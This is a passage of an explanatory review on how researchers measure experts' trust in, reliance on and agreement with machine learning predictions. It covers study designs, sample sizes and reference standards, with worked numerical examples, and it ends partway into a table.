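# Do domain experts trust machine learning predictions? Measuring agreement, reliance and joint performance

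## What it means for an expert to trust a prediction

Many professionals now see a machine learning model's prediction when they make a decision. A radiologist reads a scan beside the model's estimate of how likely a tumour is, a judge deciding on bail sees a score for the risk of reoffending, and a sales forecaster compares their own figure with a computed one. The expert usually makes the final decision, and can ignore the prediction, follow it or weigh it against their own judgement. Research on expert trust examines which of these experts do, and whether their decisions get better or worse as a result. It draws on the psychology of advice, human-computer interaction, and human factors engineering, which studied the same problem with autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers in these fields have used "trust" to mean an attitude, a behaviour and sometimes only a rate of agreement,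 so findings that appear to conflict may be about different things.

### Trust, reliance, agreement and accuracy

The usual definition of trust, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See organise these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. In this scheme, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An expert relies on a prediction by letting it determine or shift the final judgement.

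An expert who trusts a system may still not rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in their own skill. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

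In the laboratory, it is easy to get people to rely on advice they trust very little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. For some students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. Those students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them ended up with its answer on the fifth. The fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about from the start, which probably explains much of this reliance, since someone who is close to guessing has little to lose by following even a bad adviser.

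Agreement measures how often, or how closely, the expert's judgement matches the prediction, whatever the cause. A radiologist who thinks the model is worthless and never looks at its output will still agree with it on most scans, because both are right on most scans. An expert can also rely on a prediction without agreeing with it. Suppose a forecaster first expects sales of 100 units, sees a prediction of 160 and settles on 130. The forecaster has relied heavily on the model, but the final figure is as far from the prediction as it is from the forecaster's first estimate.

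Accuracy is how well a judgement matches the reference standard, which is the biopsy, later outcome or panel verdict that researchers use to score both expert and model. It can diverge from all the other measures. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes/no decisions in which seven of the model's recommendations are correct. An expert who accepts all ten scores 70%, and one who rejects all ten scores 30%. An expert who accepts exactly seven can score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept.

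### The judge-advisor set-up

To tell reliance from agreement, a researcher has to know what the expert thought before seeing the prediction. Psychologists had a procedure for this long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the decision, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they felt that existing research had ignored advice, because psychologists studied either individuals deciding alone or groups of equals deciding together. Neither description fits a patient who consults a doctor or a manager who hears from staff, because one party advises while the other decides and is responsible for the result.

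In this procedure, the judge makes an initial judgement without any influence, receives the advice, and then gives a final judgement. Researchers measure reliance by comparing the two judgements. They record whether the judge switched a yes/no answer, or how far the judge changed a numerical one.

This experimental design carried over to models with little change, partly because the earlier studies often had no human advisor present. Treffenstädt notes that in many of them, the advice was a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from a previous experiment. In a typical recent version, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the model's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had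 read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

The people in these experiments are mostly not experts. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies of advice from 2006 to 2020, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant in those experiments is a student or layperson who decides within minutes, with advice from an anonymous peer, for a small payment. Studies of AI advice also recruit mostly novices. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty of them used the multi-step procedure, and twenty recruited novices. A physician with years of practice and legal responsibility for the answer may behave quite differently, so it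 is safer to reuse the procedure with professionals than to assume the results apply to them.

In an alternative design, the expert sees the case and the prediction together and gives one judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this design because it resembles much real work. But they also define reliance as adhering to or overriding the recommendation. Without an initial judgement, every match counts as adherence, even when the expert would have reached the same answer alone. The reliance such a study reports is therefore closer to agreement in the sense given above. Raees and Papangelis similarly object that measuring alignment with the model does not show whether people were right beforehand or whether the advice changed anything.

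### One hundred cases

In an invented example, an expert and a model each answer the same 100 yes/no cases without seeing the other's answers. The expert is right in 80 cases and the model in 85. Their errors are independent, so the expert does equally well on the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Both are therefore right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases, and the other cells are calculated the same way.

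| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Expert wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The expert and the model agree in 71 of the 100 cases. Both are right in 68 and both are wrong in 3, where their answers must match because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. This expert would therefore agree with the model 71% of the time even without seeing its predictions.

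Assuming independent errors simplifies the calculation, but real errors often overlap because some cases are hard for everybody. With the same two accuracies, agreement would rise to 95 cases if the expert also got every case wrong that the model got wrong, and would fall to 65 if they never got the same case wrong. Two hospitals with equally good experts and equally good models could therefore report very different agreement before any expert had seen a prediction.

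That leaves 29 disagreements, where the expert's response to the prediction matters most. In 17 of them the model is right, so switching to its answer would correct the expert's error. In the other 12 the expert is right, and switching would introduce an error.

Overreliance means following the prediction more than its reliability warrants, and underreliance means following it less. Many studies use a simpler measure, counting the wrong predictions people accept and the correct ones they reject. Lee and See describe a case of each from before machine learning. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

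Calibrated trust matches how reliable the model is, both overall and from case to case. Lee and See call the first requirement calibration and the second resolution. An expert who expects the model to be right about 85% of the time has the overall level correct. But if the expert expects the same 85% on blurred scans, where the model might do no better than a coin toss, the trust has no resolution and will be of little use in sorting the 17 disagreements from the 12.

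Augmentation means that the expert with the model does better than the expert alone, which in the example takes more than 80 right answers. Complementarity means that the expert with the model does better than either one alone, which takes more than 85. Some papers call complementarity synergy, and definitions vary. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the team only with the model alone. This makes no difference in the example, because the model is more accurate than the expert, but it matters when the expert is more accurate. If the expert scores 90% alone and the model 80%, a team that scores 85% has achieved complementarity by their definition, even though the expert would do better without the model.

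Suppose two experts with this record see the predictions and change their minds only where they disagree with the model. The first switches in 10 of the 17 cases where switching helps and 3 of the 12 where it hurts, and so reaches complementarity with 80 + 10 − 3 = 87 right. The second switches in 8 of the helpful cases and 5 of the harmful ones, and reaches only augmentation, with 83 right. Both have switched 13 times and now agree with the model in 84 cases. A third expert who switched in 5 helpful cases and 8 harmful ones would also agree with the model in 84 cases, but would get 77 right, fewer than without the model.

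### Why asking experts is not enough

The easiest way to learn whether experts trust a model is to ask them, and researchers mostly do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covered 140 studies, of which 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. There are two broad kinds of questionnaire. One measures a person's general propensity to trust technology, and participants fill it in before using the system. The other measures trust in the particular system, and participants fill it in after a trial or a whole session. In both, participants rate a series of statements or adjectives, such as how reliable or deceptive the system seemed, and researchers combine the ratings into a score.

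In one study, people's stated trust in a model was only moderately correlated with how often they used its predictions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 crowdworkers, none of them recruited as fact-checkers, on a fact-checking task. Each saw eight claims with a model's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. Participants could also click to open two documents of evidence. For each claim, they had up to five minutes to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". After the last claim, they completed a trust questionnaire with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The correlation between the trust score and the tendency to use the prediction was 0.425, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants in how often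 they used the model's prediction.

Even the correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the model is hard to interpret. Warren and colleagues did not record participants' initial judgements, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, so some of those who chose the model's verdict had presumably reached it themselves from the evidence. Participants answered the questionnaire last, so they may also have reported trust that matched what they had just done. The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which it does not explain. These are unlikely to combine into a clearly positive correlation when the groups did not differ reliably in trust or in use of the predictions, so the most likely reason is a reversed sign somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun,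 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the same 0.425 but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", which suggests that the researchers themselves found it hard to separate the attitude from the behaviour.

Other studies point to a link of that size or weaker. The validation study *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* is better designed to measure this link, because it looked only at the 146 participants whose first decision about how urgently to seek care differed from the model's recommendation, and who could therefore change their decision to match it. Reliance correlated at 0.35 with scores on the new trust scale, at 0.24 with scores on the older Trust in Automated Systems Survey, and at 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, with scores on a scale of general propensity to trust. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed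 the literature on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and judged the average correlation across people "quite low".

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study in which 17 active-duty aviators managed several simulated flight tasks and could use automation for each. Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust also reported more trust after the trials, but neither questionnaire score predicted use of the automation. The aviators used it more for some tasks than for others, and followed the system's prompts more often when their workload was high. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a correlation as large as the one Warren and colleagues found, so it is weak evidence that trust and use are unrelated. The results do fit Lee and See's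 account of what comes between attitude and action.

Some of the weakness is measurement noise, since eight decisions give only a rough estimate of a person's tendency to follow a model. But even a better trust scale would measure one person's attitude to a whole system, while reliance varies from case to case. Warren's participants used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and a single score per person cannot capture that difference. One remedy is to ask about trust and record the decision for every case. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses did this in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Their 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 short patient descriptions, answering three trust items and accepting or rejecting the recommendation for each one.

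Questionnaires can still provide some information that behavioural records cannot. Before a hospital installs a system, they can show where clinicians expect to resist it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI somewhat or strongly for stable ward patients, and 44% said the same for critically ill patients in intensive care. Questionnaires also detect differences between groups better than differences between individuals. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated AI advisers as more reliable than human ones on average, and followed them more often (83% of the time against 65%). Only a questionnaire or an interview can identify experts who follow a model while doubting it, perhaps because they have no time to do otherwise.

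Anyone measuring trust with a scale should keep its original wording. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on the widely used Trust in Automated Systems Scale, attributes the popularity of such measures to their availability and ease of use, and warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

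## Choosing the experts, the cases and the standard of correctness

Researchers designing a study choose which experts take part, which cases they see, how often the model is wrong in those cases, and what counts as a correct answer. These choices affect how much the experts seem to rely on the model and how much of that reliance seems warranted.

### Professionals or lay people

Professionals are much harder to recruit in large numbers than lay people, who are cheap and easy to find. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, nearly all of them with novices, had 309 participants on average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies of health professionals with a median of 86 participants, after excluding 222 papers that fell below its cut-off of 30 participants.

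Lay participants may be good enough for studying how people in general combine advice with what they see. In one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 people recruited online judged whether X-rays showed a fracture, with advice that was right in 60% of trials. But people who cannot read X-rays have far less judgement of their own to weigh against the advice than radiologists do.

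Professionals often follow advice less than lay people do on the same task. Logg (2019) asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers for four estimates, two of them geopolitical forecasts. Both groups then saw identical advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. The online workers gave more weight to the advice when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than the online workers'.

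Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern when 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, the two groups were about equally accurate (70% and 71%). When they saw an AI answer that was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. But when the AI's answer was right, the tutors were wrong more often (21% against 13%).

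*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. However, the totals suggest that this count includes trials where participants already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch, so it is a poor measure of scepticism.

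None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expertise. Sixty-seven of Logg's professionals were men, while about half of the online workers were women. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The difference between experts and lay people also varies too much for researchers to correct lay results by a fixed amount. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of how expertise affects clinicians' decisions with AI. Experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did in five of them, and the other five found no clear relationship. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

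Changing the participants usually means changing the task too. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found significantly different results with dermatologists than an earlier study had found with lay people, who sorted art images into periods. The difference in results could be due to either the participants or the stakes.

Online platforms are the fastest way to recruit professionals, but researchers cannot easily check credentials there. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited doctors through Prolific, paying them $2 plus 10 cents per correct decision. It excluded anyone whose initial accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, in case they had lied about being a doctor. This check excludes people who know nothing about medicine, but not medical students or well-read amateurs.

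Recruiting through a hospital solves that problem but narrows the sample. The 38 physicians in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* had all worked in intensive care within the previous six months, but the advertising targeted a single NHS trust. About a fifth had been involved in AI research, which is probably a higher share than in the profession as a whole.

A third way to recruit experts is through their employers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Most were hired through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, at $7.50 to $13 per reading, and the rest came from a Vietnamese hospital group. The researchers compared the participants' accuracy with that of the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients,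 and found no discernible difference. This check is worth copying wherever the original diagnoses are available, because it addresses the worry that experts make less effort when no patient is waiting.

### How many readings a study needs

Researchers can measure how often experts resist a wrong prediction only in cases where the model is wrong and the expert is initially right. In the hundred invented cases of the previous section, the model was wrong in 15, and the expert was initially right in 12 of those. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 such observations. At 12 per hundred, that requires 800 readings, each being one expert's judgement of one case. Estimating the rate of switching to right predictions with the same precision requires only about 565, because the model was right and the expert initially wrong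 in 17 of the hundred cases.

These figures hold only if the readings are independent, which they rarely are. Some experts habitually defer to the model and others hardly ever do, so ten readings from one person carry less information than single readings from ten people. The usual correction is to divide the number of relevant readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant readings per expert and ρ is the correlation between two readings by the same expert. The table uses ρ = 0.2 and shows what is needed to match 96 independent observations.

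| Experts | Relevant readings needed | All readings needed | Cases per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,920 | 16,000 | 800 |
| 30 | 213 | 1,778 | 59 |
| 40 | 148 | 1,231 | 31 |
| 80 | 101 | 842 | 11 |

With 19 or fewer experts, no number of cases would be enough, so researchers who are short of experts cannot make up for the shortage by giving each one more cases.

Readings of the same case are also correlated, because some wrong predictions are more persuasive than others. If every expert reads the same hundred cases, the study contains only 15 wrong predictions. With a correlation of 0.2 between readings of the same case, readings of those 15 provide at most as much information as 75 independent observations, however many experts take part. Giving different experts different cases from a larger pool is better. Agarwal and colleagues used 324 patients and calculated standard errors that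 allowed for clustering by both radiologist and patient.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a small sample of readers. Nine readers judged 20 cases twice, with and without AI, which gave 360 readings and satisfied the study's power calculation. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, while those of the very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. But each group had only three readers, so one or two unusually credulous people, rather than inexperience, could account for the drop.

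### A natural mix of cases or extra errors

Researchers who cannot collect 800 readings can instead include more cases that the model gets wrong. If they double the errors in the example from 15 to 30 per hundred, 24 cases in a hundred can be used to measure resistance, and 400 independent readings are enough. In some fields, errors are so rare that researchers have little choice but to add more. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in breast screening, put the pooled proportion of false negatives at between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the threshold for calling a scan suspicious. Even at the highest figure, researchers would need roughly 800 ordinary scans to expect one cancer that the AI missed.

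But adding errors also changes how much trust is warranted. At the natural rate, the model in the example is right in 17 of the 29 disagreements, so an expert who cannot tell its good predictions from its bad ones does best to follow it. With 30 errors per hundred, and the expert still right 80% of the time, the model is right in only 14 of 38 disagreements, so the same expert does best to ignore it. An expert who relies on the model as much as is sensible at work will therefore look overreliant in the study. If they notice the extra errors and adapt, they will rely on it less than they would at work.

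A partial remedy is to report resistance to wrong predictions and acceptance of right ones separately, then weight the two rates by how often each situation arises in practice. This works only if experts would respond to a given case the same way under the natural mix of cases, and they may not. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that a high proportion of cancers may make readers more vigilant. The paper treats comparisons between its randomised conditions as valid, because every condition had the same mix, but does not treat its error-correction rates as estimates for ordinary screening. A study with extra errors is therefore better for comparing overreliance between two interfaces than for estimating how much a hospital should expect.

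The same compromise arises when experts check documents. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used radiology reports with 127 planted errors, a higher density than the 14.6% it found in 800 consecutive real reports. It describes the results as a stress test of detection.

The order of the errors also matters. Chen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, with four errors in each block of 20 tasks, and made its first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence early. In a block that began this way, the AI was correct on only 73% of the remaining tasks. Participants who trusted it because of the first five suggestions were drawing a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence.

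### Real or simulated predictions, and what experts know about them

Some studies use a simulated system, in which the researchers write the predictions themselves. Raees and Papangelis found simulated systems in 7 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and Jackson and colleagues found them in 12 of 45. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly which predictions are wrong. They can also show the same case to two experts, one with a right prediction and one with a wrong prediction, which separates the effect of the prediction from the difficulty of the case.

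The disadvantage is that invented errors may not resemble real ones. A real model tends to fail on particular kinds of case, such as blurred scans or rare diseases, and experts who work with it can learn where to be careful. They can't learn this if researchers scatter errors at random. Chen and colleagues compromised by using labels and explanations that GPT-4 had produced and selecting cases to reach the accuracy they wanted. A study meant to inform the purchase of a particular system needs to use that system's own predictions.

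Experts also need to know something about the model to calibrate their trust in it. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists how the algorithm had been developed and how it had performed against other radiologists, and showed them fifty example X-rays with its output. They also explained that the algorithm used only the X-ray. Some readings came with a clinical history, so radiologists who knew that the algorithm lacked it had good reason to depart from the prediction when the history suggested a different conclusion. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before they started.

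What researchers tell the experts should be true of the cases the experts will see. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but chance determined whether each recommendation was right, so both kinds were right about half the time. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials with the advisers described as tested and 4.6% with the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on the accuracy of the advice. In a study with extra model errors, researchers can be honest by giving the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and adding that this set contains more of its mistakes than usual.

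### Outcomes and the selective labels problem

The most convincing reference standard, such as a biopsy or a later event, does not depend on anyone's opinion of the case. But often the outcome is known only for cases where someone chose to act. Doctors order biopsies for patients who look ill, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

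Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans and sent 100 patients for biopsy. A model flags 30 of the other 900 scans. Each of those 30 could be a false alarm or a cancer the radiologists missed. If researchers score the model only on patients who had biopsies, they drop all 30, including any cancers it could have helped the radiologists catch. If they assume that everyone without a biopsy was healthy, they count all 30 as the model's errors.

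A model trained on such records has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model learns how likely the outcome is among people for whom a human already expected it, not among people in general. The paper proposes learning from the experts' judgement where they are very confident, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. That may be reasonable for training a model, but using the same approach as the reference standard in a study of trust would be circular, because the study would count every very confident expert judgement as correct.

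Statistical methods can recover part of the missing information. One approach uses differences between decision-makers, since a radiologist who orders fewer biopsies sends home some patients whom a more cautious one would biopsy. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea, but describes the assumptions needed for an exact estimate of a model's error as overly strong. Another approach is to accept a range of possible values. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 30 flags could be right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out ranges for comparisons between algorithms and human decisions. It reaches exact values only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. A radiologist who orders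 a biopsy because of something the record omits breaks that assumption.

Even when these methods succeed, they describe a whole population and, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, do not supply the truth about each case. Researchers studying reliance need that truth to tell whether an expert was right to switch.

Outcomes can mislead even when they are recorded for every case. If doctors treat a patient successfully, a correct warning about that patient may look like a false alarm in the records. The recorded outcome may also be only a proxy for what the expert was judging. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) analyses this problem. For instance, a social worker assesses danger to a child, which is different from predicting whether the child will enter foster care.

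### A panel of five specialists

When outcomes are missing or selectively recorded, researchers usually ask other experts to judge the correct answer. In a consensus procedure, the experts discuss each case until they agree. Discussion can reveal a finding that most of them missed, but it also lets a forceful member prevail. Alternatively, the experts answer separately and the researchers combine their answers. Chen and colleagues had two senior tutors label each response and a learning scientist settle their disagreements.

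Agarwal and colleagues set the standard of correctness using a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, each with at least ten years' experience. Medical records could not provide that standard because doctors order follow-up tests selectively and many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. Each specialist read every patient's X-ray with the clinical history and gave a probability for each condition. The researchers averaged the five probabilities and counted the condition as present if the average exceeded 0.5.

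Averaging the specialists' estimates differs from taking a majority vote. If three specialists put the probability of the condition at 45% and two put it at 95%, the vote is three to two against the condition, but the average is 65%. Averaging takes account of how confident each specialist is. It also cancels out their individual errors, but not errors they share, as when all five have learned to overlook the same sign. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues say that "accuracy" in their paper means agreement with the panel.

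They also tried other standards. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 left 94% of the answers unchanged. Another version kept only the 73% of cases where the panel's average was clearly above or below 0.5. Two more replaced the panel's readings with the participants' own, excluding those of the radiologist being evaluated, and these agreed with the panel in about 89% of cases. The study's main results on how AI predictions affected accuracy were similar under all these standards.

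The ranking of the AI against the radiologists was less stable. By the panel's standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. It was more accurate than 61% on the clear cases alone, and than 43% and 48% under the two standards built from participants' readings. The participants may share habits that the Mount Sinai specialists do not, in which case a standard built from the participants' readings would favour them. The two groups did differ in what they called abnormal, with 19% of patients abnormal by the panel's standard and 51% by the participants'. Whether a model outperforms most experts therefore depends partly on which other experts set the standard.

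### When the panel is not a safe standard

A panel's answers are a poor standard for judging a model that is more accurate than the panel. Suppose the panel is right in 90% of cases and the model in 95%, with independent errors. In a yes/no task, they will disagree in an average of 14 cases out of 100, and the model will be right in 9.5 of those. Researchers who treat the panel's answers as correct will count all 14 as model errors and report the model's accuracy as 86%. An expert who wisely accepts the model's prediction when the panel is wrong will appear overreliant.

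The opposite distortion occurs if the panel members have seen the model's output. If this leads them to adopt 5 of the model's 15 errors in the earlier example, its measured accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. The expert was right in about four of those five cases but is now scored as wrong, so switching from the right answer to the model's wrong one counts as an improvement. This can go unnoticed when researchers take the reference standard from old clinical reports written by doctors who were already using the model.

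Some standards avoid both problems. A forecast can be checked against what happened, regardless of what anyone thought of it. One of Logg's questions was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, and it fell just short. A medical test gives an equally independent answer if every patient, or a random sample of patients, receives it. Researchers also know the answer when they plant the errors themselves, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

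If only a panel is available, its members should work without seeing the model's output or the participants' answers, and with more information than the model or the participants had, such as later scans and the patient's subsequent history. Researchers can then repeat the analysis on only the cases where the panel was sure. This removes many doubtful answers, but it also removes many of the hard cases where an expert would most want a second opinion. If researchers have good reason to think the model is better than any panel they could assemble, they can still measure how far experts move towards its predictions, but not whether the experts were right to do so.

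## Recording the expert's judgement before and after the prediction

To measure reliance exactly, researchers would need two judgements from the same expert on the same case at the same moment, one made with the prediction and one without. This is impossible because an expert who has seen the prediction can't then judge the case without knowing it, and one who answers first has spent longer on the case by the time they answer again with the prediction. Each study design therefore uses a substitute for one of the two judgements, such as an earlier answer by the same expert or a colleague's answer, and the design's weaknesses depend on which substitute it uses.

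### Answering, seeing the prediction and revising

The sequential design is the judge-advisor procedure carried out in a single sitting. The expert judges each case before seeing the prediction and again minutes later, after seeing it, so researchers know which judgements changed and by how much.

One weakness of sequential studies is anchoring, which means that an expert's final judgement is closer to the initial one than it would have been if the expert had never stated it. Schoeffer and colleagues give it as one of their reasons for studying designs without an initial judgement. An expert who sticks to an initial judgement is not necessarily anchored, because the judgement may rest on good evidence. To detect anchoring, researchers therefore have to compare participants in a sequential study with others who saw the prediction from the start.

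The second-look problem distorts the results in the opposite direction. People who reread a case notice things they missed, correct slips and change their minds, even without a model. In a simple sequential study, all of these changes count as effects of the prediction. In the earlier example of 100 cases, one expert switched in 10 of the 17 cases where the model was right and the expert was initially wrong. If this expert would have corrected 3 of those 17 errors just by looking again, the prediction accounts for only about 7 of the 10 corrections.

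Some published comparisons cannot separate the software's help from the benefit of looking twice. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026), six radiologists read chest X-rays without software and then reread them with it in the same sitting. The paper acknowledges that its analysis did not control for repeated exposure or reading order.

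A control arm separates the effect of the prediction from the second-look effect. After the expert gives an initial judgement, a computer randomly decides whether to show the prediction or only a request to review the answer. The expert has the same amount of time to give a final judgement in both conditions. The effect of the prediction is the difference in how often experts change their judgement with and without it. Randomising by case rather than by expert lets each expert serve as their own control.

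Experts may also put less effort into the initial judgement when they know that help is coming. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises this concern in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. If readers report too little when they read a scan unaided, the software looks more useful than it is. The FDA suggests ending a random fraction of cases after the unaided reading and revealing which ones only once the reader has answered, so that readers have to treat every initial judgement as possibly their final one.

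This remedy does not measure the second-look effect, because the cases that end early get no second look. A study can address both problems by randomly assigning each case to end early, get a second look without the prediction, or get a second look with it.

### Reading the same case again weeks later

In a washout design, the expert reads each case once without the prediction and once with it, in sessions far enough apart that they forget their first answer and cannot anchor on it.

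The order of aided and unaided sessions can affect the comparison between them. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated software marks, then read them again without marks at least two weeks later. Because all three followed this order, practice or boredom could have affected the comparison, and any marks they remembered could have influenced the unaided reading. The usual solution is a crossover, in which experts read half the cases with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second, so any general difference between the sessions cancels out. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015) describes a version with three conditions. Experienced readers examined colon scans unaided, with software throughout, or with software only after an unaided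 reading, in random order and with at least a month between readings of the same scan.

There is no agreed length for the washout. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data if the gap is different. *Bringing light to the reading room* (2026) used a washout of more than six months, citing a 2011 finding that radiologists clearly recognised images they saw again after a short period. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) reviewed 110 experiments with human observers, mostly to see how researchers had dealt with memory bias. Of the 68 experiments open to this bias, 46 used a time gap, while 15 ordered the conditions in ways that could create it.

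Researchers can test memory by mixing old images with new ones and asking experts which ones they recognise, as in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (2026). But an expert may recognise an X-ray without remembering the model's prediction for it, and only a remembered prediction would bias an unaided reading.

Experts are not perfectly consistent, even when they have completely forgotten a case. Suppose an expert would get a borderline case right 60% of the time. If the expert gets it wrong in the first session, there is still a 60% chance of a right answer in the second, even without a prediction. If the expert is shown a correct prediction in the second session, the researchers will count that right answer as accepting good advice. The cases an expert initially got wrong include many borderline ones, so the error can be large. Washout designs are therefore better for estimating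 the average effect of the prediction than for counting individual switches. Researchers who want to count switches can have experts read some cases unaided in both sessions and subtract the changes they find there.

### Comparing different experts or different cases

A parallel design randomly divides the experts into a group that sees predictions and a group that doesn't. Nobody reads a case twice, so neither memory nor a second look can affect the result. But the comparison shows only the net effect. If the group with predictions is right in 85% of cases and the other group in 80%, the predictions may have corrected 5 errors per hundred cases and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused 10. These two possibilities would call for very different training. Experts also vary a lot in skill, so the groups have to be large.

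Alternatively, each expert sees predictions for some cases and not for others. This removes differences between experts from the comparison, as long as researchers randomise the cases separately for each expert. It still doesn't record an expert's judgement of the same case before and after seeing the prediction.

In the concurrent design, which Schoeffer and colleagues prefer, the expert sees the prediction from the start and gives one judgement. If experts work without the prediction in a randomly chosen part of the study, researchers can measure the prediction's average effect under realistic conditions. Without this unaided part, they can measure only agreement and accuracy.

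### Three designs in one chest X-ray experiment

A study that combines several designs is more convincing than a study that uses a single design, because each design has different weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs in their experiment with 227 radiologists.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Readings per radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
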